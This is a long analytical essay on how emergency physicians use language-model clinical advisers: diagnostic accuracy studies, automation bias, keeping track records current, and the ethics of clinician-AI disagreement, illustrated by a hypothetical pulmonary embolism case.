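A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. If a doctor describes a patient, it can reply in full sentences with possible diagnoses, a drug dose or a treatment plan. Most earlier advisers answered one question, such as whether a coronary artery was blocked. A doctor can type anything into a language model, so nobody can list in advance every task on which it would need a track record.

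Language models also give a fluent argument with almost every answer, whereas a dispatcher in Copenhagen saw an alert with no explanation. A doctor needs time to read the argument and even more time to check it. The stated reasons may also have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

### What emergency doctors ask

The largest study of such use concerns OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions with a language model and cites published research and guidelines. Researchers analysed 271 million queries that 952,008 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants made between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 in that time, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Doctors asked about treatment and management in 33.1 per cent of their queries and about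 diagnosis in 13.9 per cent. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data.

Emergency doctors went outside their own specialty in 88 per cent of their queries to an AI platform, compared with 35 per cent for cancer and blood specialists, according to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). This is partly because emergency departments treat conditions that have their own specialists, such as heart attacks, seizures and broken wrists. But it also means that emergency doctors often consult the platform about subjects they know less well, where good advice is most useful and bad advice is hardest to spot.

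Surveys suggest that many emergency doctors, but far from all, use language models for clinical decisions. *Real-World Usage and Perceptions of LLMs Among Emergency Physicians* (Okada, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 survey of 362 emergency doctors in Japan. Four in five had used a language model, and 43.1 per cent named clinical decision support as one of their purposes. Younger doctors used the models more often. *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence* (Shy, Baloescu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 658 American emergency doctors, of whom 31 per cent used AI tools that their hospital had not provided, such as ChatGPT. The respondents made up only 2 per cent of the professional college's members, and doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

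*The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025) describes two emergency doctors' views on using AI. Hashim Kareemi, in Vancouver, had a patient who developed skin swelling while taking a drug. He asked OpenEvidence for alternatives, and it listed drugs, doses and the risk that the swelling would return. He thinks doctors should open the cited sources before acting, even for a simple change of medication. Alister Martin, in Boston, has about three minutes to learn a patient's history when an ambulance arrives, and he compares closing the pop-ups in the medical record to a sword fight. He would rather have a summary of the patient's chart than a suggested diagnosis.

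### A comparison on real emergency patients

The strongest comparison of a language model with doctors on real emergency patients comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, on the records of 76 patients chosen at random from those admitted to a general medical ward or medical intensive care over two weeks. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), described the method.

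The model and two experienced specialists in internal medicine received the same text from three stages of each patient's care. At each stage they could list up to five possible diagnoses. The table shows how often the list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | Text supplied | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, complaint, vital signs, nurse's note and presumed diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
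| Emergency doctor's assessment | History, examination, test results and the doctor's reasoning | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | Admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Two other doctors determined the correct diagnosis by reading each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits. A program reduced all the answers to plain ranked lists, which the doctors scored from 0 to 5 without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They could seldom tell. Before discussing their differences, they gave the same score to only 54 per cent of the lists, so deciding what counts as "very close" involved some judgement.

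The model's advantage was greatest when the least information was available. At triage, the model listed the correct diagnosis for nine more patients than the better physician did, and at admission for two more. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages. This supports consulting a model early, since a doctor who can wait for test results has less to gain from its advice.

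The paper doesn't report how often the model was right when a particular physician was wrong, but the totals limit the possible range. At triage, the model succeeded for 51 patients and the better physician for 42, so the model alone must have succeeded for between 9 and 34 patients, and the physician alone for between 0 and 25. When only one of them listed the diagnosis, it was the model at least 58 per cent of the time. That is a reason to take the model's list seriously, though if the figure was as low as 58 per cent, the physician would have been the better guide in about two out of five of these cases.

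### From a list to a decision

A doctor given a list of five possible diagnoses still has to decide what to do. Usually at most one or two of the five are correct. The Boston study's scores would improve with every correct diagnosis on the list, however many unnecessary tests the others prompted. Suppose a model lists a dangerous blood clot for 30 of every 100 patients with chest pain, and two of those 30 have one. If the doctor scans all 30, the list helps to find two clots but also leads to 28 scans that find none.

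The text also contained much human judgement. The triage notes included the nurse's presumed diagnosis, and the later notes included the doctors' own reasoning. Both physicians read the same notes as the model, so the comparison was fair, but a model that scores 72.4 per cent after reading an emergency doctor's assessment might score lower without it. The researchers also collected the later notes at the end of the emergency visit, when many urgent decisions had already been made, so some of the advice they tested would have come too late, as with the recorded calls in Copenhagen.

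The two specialists in the comparison had never met the patients and had only the text. An emergency doctor can see that somebody is grey and sweating, hear how they breathe and ask another question. The study therefore does not show that the model would have done better than the doctors who treated these patients. It also left out everyone whom the department sent home, and a missed heart attack may do most harm in those patients.

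The study did not test how patients fare when doctors use the model. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions are often about who needs care first, whether to admit the patient and what to do immediately. Several scientists made similar points in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon in Edinburgh, wanted studies showing that such tools reduce harm and avoid unnecessary tests. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield observed that nobody had analysed where the model fails, so its errors might be concentrated among older patients or those who speak little English.

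The results are better evidence for diagnosis than for treatment, but doctors ask OpenEvidence about treatment more than twice as often as they ask about diagnosis. In a separate experiment on treatment and other management decisions, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, had a median score of 89 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for doctors using conventional resources. The experiment used only five written cases and a scoring guide drawn up by experts. Like the scoring of intensive care advice, it measured how well answers matched expert opinion, not whether patients would do better.

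Emergency doctors worry most about the few diagnoses they must not miss. On 18 teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92 per cent of these diagnoses at triage, which was not significantly more than doctors listed. A higher overall score may therefore come from naming more of the less urgent conditions.

### Four weeks in a working department

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week prospective study of SHAKED, an adviser built on several language models, in a busy hospital. The study covered 1,138 patients in two emergency units that ran side by side, only one of which had the software.

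Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations with other specialists took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with the software, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.077).

These results are encouraging but don't establish safety. If doctors used a tool for 300 patients and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as one in 100. An "appropriate" answer may also repeat what the doctor already planned to do. To learn whether the advice improved care, researchers would need to compare missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and deaths in many more patients.

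The share of doctors who used SHAKED fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28 per cent with each additional hour on shift. If that rate held throughout, a doctor with a 50 per cent chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 12 per cent chance six hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That is plausible, but hours worked do not measure fatigue. Doctors may also have fewer new patients to assess late in a shift, or be busy handing patients over to colleagues.

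If fatigue is the cause, doctors stop asking for advice when their own judgement may be at its weakest. They still used the system for some tasks, however, and the odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. A hospital might gain more by using a model for a few such tasks than by offering it for every patient.

### Reasons that the doctor has no time to check

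Some language models generate intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before their final answer. This tends to make the answer more accurate. Many products show users this text or a summary of it, which reads like a person working through a problem. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, warn that such text can encourage people to defer to the model for the wrong reasons. They cite studies in which the text did not accurately reflect how the model produced its answer.

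They argue that text resembling reasoning leads people to treat the software as something that thinks, but that people defer to it only when they also believe it knows more than they do. The danger is that fluent reasoning and general claims about AI outperforming doctors encourage that belief even where nobody has tested the software on the task in question.

Such a belief can turn advice into a pre-emptive reason, which is a reason to follow an authority instead of weighing its view alongside one's own evidence. Lack and colleagues give an example from an earlier study, in which an AI explanation contradicted known medical facts. Some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't", taking the contradiction as a sign of their own ignorance even though they had the evidence to reject the explanation.

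Lack and colleagues recommend that developers and users stop asking models to explain their answers to users. Their paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment. The clinical studies they cite mostly examined other kinds of explanation. These explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to advice but did not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. The findings justify distrusting explanations as a safeguard, but they are weaker support for removing them, because a reason can be useful even if the model did not use it to reach the answer.

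For example, if a model recommends another drug for Kareemi's patient with swollen skin and cites a study of how often the swelling returns, Kareemi can open the study and check whether its findings support the recommendation, whatever happened inside the model. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish between explaining how a system reached a judgement and justifying that judgement. The cited study can justify the advice even if it explains nothing about the software. London argues that lithium and aspirin are acceptable for a similar reason.

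The hidden cause of a model's answer matters more when the doctor has already counted it. Suppose a triage nurse writes "panic attack?" in the notes, and the model's answer depends almost entirely on those words, but its stated reasons are the patient's age, fast breathing and normal oxygen level. The doctor starts with even odds of a panic attack and doubles them because of the nurse's opinion, giving a probability of 67 per cent. If the doctor then triples the odds because the model seems to have reached the same view independently, the probability rises to 86 per cent. It should have stayed at 67 per cent, because the model's answer only repeated the nurse's opinion.

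Even a reason that can be checked may take too long to check. A 300-word answer takes about 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If the doctor also opens two cited studies and spends a minute on each, the total is longer than the three minutes Martin has to read the patient's history. The doctor also has to examine the patient in that time.

The doctor can still check the claim that would most change the decision. If the model recommends a drug because the patient has no kidney disease, the doctor can look at the latest kidney test without reading the rest of the argument. This protects the patient against one important error, but the doctor has to rely on the model's track record for the others. People seldom make even such checks unprompted. Lack and colleagues cite a study of Google's AI search summaries in which fewer than 1 per cent of users clicked through to a source. Doctors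 treating patients have more reason to check a source than these users did, though they also have less time to do it.

### Accepting wrong advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) studied how time pressure affects the use of AI advice, before language models were common in hospitals. Members of the public prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation before deciding, some had to give their own answer first, and some received no advice. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen and some without.

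Under time pressure, participants who saw the recommendation first were faster than those in the other conditions but relied more on the AI when it was wrong. This difference did not appear among participants without timers. People who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. In a further analysis, participants who seldom over-relied did better with the AI than either people working without it or the AI alone, but over-reliers did not.

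The results support the worry that haste makes automation bias worse, although logic puzzles about aliens are very different from emergency medicine, and participants could work out each correct answer from the rules.

In a 2025 randomised trial of automation bias, Qazi and colleagues found that physicians who received deliberately flawed advice from a language model diagnosed written cases less accurately than physicians who received advice without those errors. The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead trained doctors, but the researchers chose how many errors to plant. Predicting the effect in a hospital would also require knowing how often the model is wrong there and how much its correct answers help.

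Experience offers some protection against incorrect advice. Lack and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin diseases, in which people without medical training showed more automation bias when they saw explanations written by a language model. Experienced primary care physicians were more resistant to incorrect advice. This is mildly reassuring for emergency medicine because primary care physicians, like emergency physicians, are not skin specialists, but it is less reassuring about a trainee who asks about a disease they have never seen.

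### Rejecting right advice

A doctor who ignores correct advice can harm a patient as much as one who follows bad advice, but the mistake is harder to notice. Following bad advice leaves evidence, such as an unnecessary drug. When a doctor dismisses a correct diagnosis, the record may show only that the patient got worse, and nobody may remember that the software had listed that diagnosis.

Brodeur and colleagues include results from an earlier experiment that suggest how large this loss could be. On six difficult written cases, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had a median score of 92 per cent by itself. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, barely more than the 74 per cent scored by doctors with conventional resources.

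Doctors lost at most some of the missing 16 points by rejecting correct advice. They may have received worse answers than the researchers did because they asked the model different questions. The scoring also gave credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis and for proposing next steps. A model readily writes such lists, while a busy doctor may leave out what seems obvious. But if the doctors did receive answers as good as the researchers', they would have scored higher by copying them.

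In the experiment on management decisions, by contrast, GPT-4 alone scored 42 per cent, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41 per cent, and doctors without it scored 34 per cent. Xing suggested to the Science Media Centre that the doctors may have been deferring to GPT-4 unconsciously. The averages are compatible with that, but doctors who accepted some answers and rejected others could also have reached a similar score. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing each doctor's view before and after the advice.

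An invented example shows why researchers need to measure both mistakes. A doctor and a model disagree about the diagnosis of 100 patients. The model is right about 40, the doctor's first opinion is right about 30, and both are wrong about the other 30.

| Invented example | Right advice accepted (of 40) | Doctor's right answers kept (of 30) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 40 | 0 | 40 |
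| Always keeps the first opinion | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Judges each case | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| Judges each case after a warning about automation bias | 16 | 27 | 43 |

The doctor who judges each case does better than one who always defers, despite giving up 12 correct opinions for wrong advice. A warning about automation bias cuts that number to 3, but the doctor then rejects 24 correct suggestions instead of 12 and makes three fewer correct diagnoses overall. A study that counted only how often the doctor gave up a correct opinion would report the warning as a great success.

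In general, let *R* be the number of disagreements in which the model is right, and *D* the number in which the doctor's first opinion is right. Let *a* be the share of the model's right answers that the doctor accepts, and *b* the share of the doctor's own right answers that they abandon. The doctor makes *a* × *R* + (1 − *b*) × *D* correct diagnoses, so judging each case beats deference when

(1 − *b*) × *D* > (1 − *a*) × *R*.

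The left side counts the correct opinions that the doctor keeps, and the right side counts the correct suggestions that the doctor rejects. As models improve, *R* grows and *D* shrinks, so doctors' own judgement remains worthwhile only if they get better at recognising correct advice. If some mistakes are more dangerous than others, each mistake needs a weight, as in the threshold rule for Copenhagen.

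Measures against automation bias can easily make doctors more likely to dismiss advice they should follow. Swaroop and colleagues note that asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance, but that experts who have already spent effort on a case may pay less attention to the recommendation. Pardoux and Kerasidou favour deciding first when using ECG software. A hospital that adopts this order could use its records of the doctor's and the software's opinions to check whether its doctors now dismiss too much advice.

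SHAKED shows that good advice can also go unused simply because doctors don't read it. Reviewers approved nearly every output they saw, but by the end of the study most doctors were not opening the model's advice, so they weren't weighing its reasons against their own.

### Records that go out of date

The Leeds program used the same table of frequencies for every patient until somebody changed it. A language model's track record is harder to keep current because the model, its instructions and the way doctors use it can all change after it is studied.

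*Science* published the Boston study in April 2026, 16 months after OpenAI released o1. By then newer models had replaced o1, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. They expect newer models to perform at least as well, and the overall trend supports them, with GPT-4 scoring 42 per cent on the management cases and the later o1-preview scoring 89 per cent.

A model that is better on average can still make new mistakes. On 70 published diagnostic cases, o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on 17, equally well on 48 and worse on 5. A doctor who had learned when to trust GPT-4 would have wrongly trusted o1-preview on some of those five. Knowing where a model does badly, such as which tracings a heart attack network reads badly, helps a doctor decide when to discount its answer. If the model changes often, that knowledge may be out of date before doctors have acquired it.

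The text a model receives, called the prompt, also affects the result. In the Boston study, o1 received complete notes and standard instructions. A doctor in a hurry may type two lines and leave out the drug that explains the symptoms. Products such as OpenEvidence also search for publications and give the model what they find, so the same question may produce a different answer after a new guideline appears. The difference in scores between GPT-4 alone and doctors using GPT-4 shows that a model's own score may not predict how well people perform when they use it.

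Use of these tools also changes over time. The average OpenEvidence user went from 18 queries a month at the start of 2024 to 39.5 by mid-2026. A doctor who consults a tool only about unusual cases will see a different error rate from one who asks about every patient, and may check the tool's sources more carefully.

When records are missing, people may rely on a tool's popularity instead. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) contrasts OpenEvidence's rapid spread through popularity with the aims of evidence-based medicine. It reports that a study from the Mayo Clinic, an investor in the company, praised the platform's accuracy on five cases, while a paper in *Nature* found that it did less well than general models on clinical benchmarks. The company's founder replied that there was no contest over which tool doctors use and trust. But doctors can trust a tool for its speed or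 convenience. Five cases are also too few to show much, since a tool that is right only half the time would get all five correct about once in 32 attempts.

A hospital could build its own record of a model's performance by fixing the model version and the standard prompt, and keeping a set of past cases from its emergency department. Before each update, it would run the new version on the same cases and have doctors score the answers without knowing which version produced them. It would also need to log what doctors ask, since a test built on complete notes is weak evidence of how the model handles two-line questions.

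A hospital comparing two versions of a language model on separate groups of patients would need about 250 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 67 to 55 per cent. Running both versions on the same patients would usually require fewer patients, but doctors would still have to score hundreds of answers. The hospital would also have to collect cases of rare diseases separately, because a random sample of a few hundred emergency patients may include none.

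## A disagreement over treating a clot in the lung

In most of the cases so far, the clinician and the software could disagree about the diagnosis. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a case in which they agree on the diagnosis but disagree about the treatment. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The clot is small and lies in one of the smaller branches.

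Pozzi and colleagues cite a death rate of up to 30 per cent for untreated pulmonary embolism. Doctors usually give anticoagulants such as heparin, which stop the clot from growing and new ones from forming but can cause severe bleeding. Some studies suggest that small clots in small arteries do not always need treatment, especially in patients who are likely to bleed. The evidence is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

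PE-TER, the AI adviser in the case, is hypothetical, and Pozzi and colleagues know of no real system that recommends treatment for pulmonary embolism. PE-TER can recommend close monitoring without drugs, a short course of anticoagulants, a full dose of anticoagulants, or drugs that dissolve the clot. In the case, it is well validated and the hospital has used it for more than five years. It recommends the full dose of anticoagulants for this patient, but Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers monitoring.

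PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians, so neither has the better record. Pozzi and colleagues avoid the word "accuracy" for treatment recommendations because it fits diagnoses better. Five years of routine use do not by themselves show how often PE-TER was right when doctors disagreed with it, which was the figure that mattered most in Copenhagen.

The two sides also have different information:

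| Information | PE-TER | Dr Parker |
|---|---|---|
| The scan | Yes | Yes |
| Results of treatment in many similar patients | Yes | Only from research and experience |
| Earlier bleeding and kidney disease | Unclear | Yes |
| How the patient looks and responds | No | Yes |
| The patient's worries about anticoagulants | No | Yes |

The third row is unclear because the case contains conflicting evidence. PE-TER can adjust its advice for patients with a high risk of bleeding. But Pozzi and colleagues also write that it compares this patient with others who are stable and generally healthy, a poor match for someone with kidney disease and earlier bleeding. Whether Dr Parker has good reason to reject the advice depends partly on this detail.

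### Deferring to PE-TER

Pozzi and colleagues take the case for deference from two articles. In 2020, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens considered a dermatologist and a program that classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. They thought it hard to say how far the dermatologist should change her mind without knowing how the program reached its answer. But they reasoned that developers had probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts, so "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice".

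If five doctors are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84 per cent of the time, so a program that reproduced the majority view would do better than any one of them. PE-TER instead compares the patient with past patients and recommends the treatment that gave them the best results, so Grote and Berens's reason does not directly apply to it.

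Bjerring and Busch, whose breast cancer example Holm borrowed, made a stronger claim in 2021. They argued that if an AI system is more reliable than the doctor, she has a duty to bring her medical verdict into line with it. They worried that doing so would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. They allowed that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from following the system, but she would have to justify the exception.

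Neither argument requires Dr Parker to give the full dose. The duty that Bjerring and Busch describe applies only if the adviser is better than human experts, and PE-TER is only as good as its human colleagues. Even if PE-TER were better, its advice would settle only what she should believe about the likely results of each treatment. Bjerring and Busch thought this could conflict with her duties to the patient.

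Pozzi and colleagues object to deference on broader grounds. They argue that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs compared with doctors. An AI's good record also leaves out experienced clinicians' tacit knowledge and trained gut feeling, as well as what patients say about their own illness. They add that a doctor owes the patient an explanation of her reasons, which she may be unable to give if she has simply followed opaque software.

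Some of these objections have little force against PE-TER. Exaggerated claims about other systems do not count against PE-TER, which the case assumes is well validated. Gut feeling is a weak reason to override advice, since the clinicians Dawes, Faust and Meehl described were often wrong when they overrode formulas. But Dr Parker does not have to rely on gut feeling, because she can point out that the patient is stable, has bled before and is worried about the drug. If she followed PE-TER, she could also give the patient an honest reason, that similar patients did best on the full dose, though she might not be able to say why PE-TER classed those patients as similar.

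### Overriding PE-TER

Many guidelines, and some laws, require that clinicians be able to override an AI system. One international guideline from 2025 calls for ways to overrule an AI system's predictions "when necessary". Pozzi and colleagues object that this wording lets the doctor decide when it is necessary, so a doctor who dislikes algorithms could use it to dismiss good advice. They add that a choice between only following and overriding leaves out the options in between. For example, after seeing PE-TER's recommendation, Dr Parker might decide on a short course of anticoagulants.

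The power to override settles who decides, but gives that person no guidance on what to do. Dr Parker would comply with a guideline that only gave her this power whether she gave the full dose, monitored the patient or chose the short course, as long as the decision was hers.

Overriding can also do harm. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of the Smiler, a roller coaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, where a person overrode a computerised safety system in 2015 and the crash seriously injured five people. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the example isn't medical and that researchers have barely studied harm from overriding correct medical AI. One crash is also weak evidence of how often people are wrong to override a machine, since false alarms that staff rightly ignore don't make the news.

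Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that doctors have freedom of judgement because it helps them serve the patient. In their view, doctors have no right to ignore a system that demonstrably leads them to better decisions. But doctors may override its advice, and sometimes must, if they can give reasons why it is not best for a particular patient.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, give the doctor a "prerogative to be wrong" because she, unlike software, can take responsibility for the decision. But they still expect her to have reasons for rejecting any plausible advice, beyond her willingness to take the blame.

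By this standard, Dr Parker may override PE-TER if she can point to something about this patient that makes the full dose a bad choice. Normally treating such clots differently would not be enough. The earlier bleeding is a strong reason if PE-TER left it out, but a much weaker one otherwise.

A doctor may also have her own reasons to avoid an override. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a thyroid nodule that a clinician judges harmless and an AI tool flags as probably cancerous. To override the tool, the clinician has to document and justify not taking a biopsy, and reassure the patient. If the tool was right, the patient may come to harm. Dr Parker could feel the same pressure to go along with PE-TER, but that would not be the safe option, because the full dose could also kill the patient.

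### Asking a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". If an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's, another doctor must give a second opinion. If the AI and the first doctor agree, nothing more needs to happen. They wrote the rule for diagnosis, but Pozzi and colleagues think it can also cover treatment.

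The rule relies on a difference between colleagues and software. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence. Software does not respond to a doctor's reasons. She could change its settings until its advice matched her view, but then it would no longer be a check on her judgement.

Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her diagnosis but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think the doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

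The analogy gives her a good reason to look for another opinion if she has time, but a less convincing reason to disregard the colleague's record. If she could reach nobody else, she would be foolish to carry on as though an excellent colleague had agreed with her. Kempt and Nagel reply that a track record is a general argument that does not settle a specific disagreement. That is true of an overall record, but less true of one that covers only past disagreements of the same kind.

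It also matters whether the doctor or the software makes a diagnosis first. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, foresee that doctors may wait for the software's answer and then fit their own diagnosis to it. To prevent this, they suggest building software that only responds to a diagnosis the doctor has already made, or relying on professional ethics.

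Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time, and that treatment for pulmonary embolism works only if it is prompt. The second doctor might also recommend yet another treatment, such as drugs to dissolve the clot, and might share the first doctor's biases. Even if the two doctors agreed, they might still disagree with PE-TER.

The objection about time is weaker than it looks in this case, because the patient is stable, the clot is small, and Dr Parker already plans to wait and watch. She could describe the case to a specialist by phone in five minutes, and the delay is unlikely to do the patient much harm. Five minutes could matter a great deal for a patient with a large clot and falling blood pressure, but few doctors would choose monitoring for that patient, so this disagreement would be unlikely to arise.

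Kempt and Nagel allow one exception to their rule, when no doctor is available and laypeople have to use the software, because they think the need for care then outweighs worries about responsibility. They don't discuss a doctor who is present but cannot reach a colleague in time. By the same reasoning, she could act without a second opinion, but she would still have to decide whether to follow the software or her own judgement.

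Jongsma and Sand (2022) raise another objection to the rule in a published reply, *Agree to disagree*. They argue that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does, because a doctor and an AI system may reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. If so, the rule should also require a second doctor when the first doctor and the AI system agree. Diagnosis would then take longer than it did before the hospital bought the software, and Jongsma and Sand consider this delay a strong reason to reject the rule.

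Agreement between a doctor and an adviser doesn't guarantee that they are right. A doctor who takes it as proof may stop looking, an error that Pozzi and colleagues discuss as "false confirmation". But disagreements deserve more checking than agreements. Suppose a doctor and an adviser answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients. Each is right about 80 of them, and their errors are independent. They will agree about 68 patients and both be wrong about 4 of those. They will disagree about the other 32, and the doctor will be wrong about 16. A second doctor who checks only the disagreements sees fewer than half as many patients as one who checks only the agreements, and can catch four times as many of the first doctor's errors. The advantage shrinks if the doctor and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes, because more of the doctor's errors are then among the agreements.

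### Advice that replaces the doctor's own reasons

Pozzi and colleagues think that deference, overriding and second opinions all assume that somebody must be the authority. They use Arnon Keren's 2007 definition, under which an authority on a subject who expresses a belief gives other people evidence for it and also a pre-emptive reason to disregard other evidence they may have on the question.

The idea goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who applied it to action. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator want the arbitrator to weigh their reasons for them. The decision then replaces those reasons. If they kept weighing those reasons alongside it, they would gain little from arbitration. On Raz's account, someone has authority over you if you would do better by following them than by trying to act on your reasons yourself. In a 2012 book, Linda Zagzebski extended this account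 to belief.

The clinicians in Leli and Filskov's study would have made more correct diagnoses by always accepting the statistical rule's answer, which is why a person might want to set their own evidence aside. But a doctor who is good at spotting an adviser's mistakes would do worse by always accepting its answer, so the case for pre-emption depends on how well she can spot them.

PE-TER does not meet Raz's condition, because there is no evidence that Dr Parker would do better by following it. Even if it met the condition, the pre-emption would have limits. An arbitrator's decision replaces only the reasons the arbitrator was supposed to weigh. If PE-TER has already taken the earlier bleeding into account, Dr Parker should not count it again as a reason against the full dose. But PE-TER has no information about the patient's worries or what Dr Parker can see at the bedside, so its advice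 cannot replace reasons based on them.

The opposite approach is to treat the output as one more piece of evidence. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) call this the "ordinary evidence model" in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. In this model, a doctor uses the output as she would a measurement or a research result, and her expertise and professional ethics ensure that she uses it well. Gundersen and Bærøe think this puts too much responsibility on doctors, who cannot properly account for a decision without knowing what uncertainties or biases lie behind the output.

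Pozzi and colleagues also want doctors to weigh the output against everything else they know. They make an exception for software whose result can stand alone, such as programs that detect diabetic eye disease in images. But Dr Parker can weigh PE-TER's advice properly only if she knows which facts went into it. Otherwise she may count the earlier bleeding twice or leave it out. A list of those facts would help her avoid both errors, even if nobody could explain how PE-TER had combined them.

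### Equals with different information

Philosophers who study disagreement have mostly asked what people should do when they disagree with a peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. In David Christensen's well-known example from 2007, two friends at a restaurant each work out in their heads each person's share of the bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they are usually equally good at such sums, neither has a reason to favour their own answer until they check. On this view, called the equal-weight view, people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own.

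Kempt and Nagel apply the view to doctors who interpret the same evidence differently. They deny that an AI system can be a peer in this sense, since it cannot exchange reasons. The lung-clot case raises a separate problem because PE-TER and Dr Parker have not seen the same evidence, though they may perform equally well.

Averaging the two estimates can then give the wrong answer. In another invented example, 5 per cent of patients with such clots have a major bleed on the full dose. PE-TER finds something in the laboratory results that doubles the odds of a bleed, and estimates the risk at 9.5 per cent. Dr Parker learns something at the bedside that triples the odds, and estimates the risk at 13.6 per cent. The average is 11.6 per cent. But both findings apply to this patient, and if they are independent, the odds are six times the original. That makes the risk 24 per cent, well above either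 estimate.

The friends in the restaurant disagree because at least one of them has made a mistake, whereas PE-TER and Dr Parker may both have reasoned correctly from what they knew. Pozzi and colleagues draw here on the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who pointed out that the usual debates about disagreement leave out parties as different as humans and AI systems. Pozzi and colleagues argue that if the two sides rely on different signs, they are independent sources and their conclusions may complement each other.

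To combine the two findings, Dr Parker would need to know that PE-TER had started from 5 per cent and raised its estimate to 9.5 per cent. If the screen displayed only "full dose", she would have to choose between two conclusions instead of using both sets of evidence.

A restaurant bill also has a correct total that anyone can check. Guidelines do not settle whether this patient should take anticoagulants, and neither will the outcome, because a patient who bleeds on the full dose might have died of a clot without it.

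### Finding the source of the disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues would first ask why the doctor and the adviser disagree. The two may have used different evidence, weighed the same evidence differently, or had different priorities. Two cautious advisers can recommend opposite plans if one chooses the full dose to guard against another clot and the other chooses monitoring to guard against a bleed.

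Kempt and colleagues had earlier made a related distinction, using three patients with suspected breast cancer. In one case, the doctor writes down the wrong treatment history. In another, the software misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in someone who feels well. These two conflicts end when someone finds the error, so they don't need a theory of disagreement. In the remaining case, the doctor sees no cancer and the software reports an early one, but the doctor can understand how it might have reached that result. Kempt and colleagues call only this case a "meaningful disagreement".

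Pozzi and colleagues list many ways a doctor can respond to a disagreement that remains, such as suspending her judgement, looking for more evidence, repeating a test, changing the dose or type of treatment, or referring the patient to a specialist. They believe disagreement can make doctors more cautious and more critical of their own views. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma similarly want software that encourages doctors to treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty and to reassess their assumptions.

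Much of this takes time. Pozzi and colleagues reject the second opinion partly because of the delay, but repeating a scan or referring the patient would usually take longer than phoning a colleague. They also conclude that no standard protocol should govern every disagreement, and that the right response depends on the context, the patient's condition, and the doctor's knowledge and confidence. This is sensible general advice, but it doesn't cover what a doctor with five minutes should check first or what to do if time runs out.

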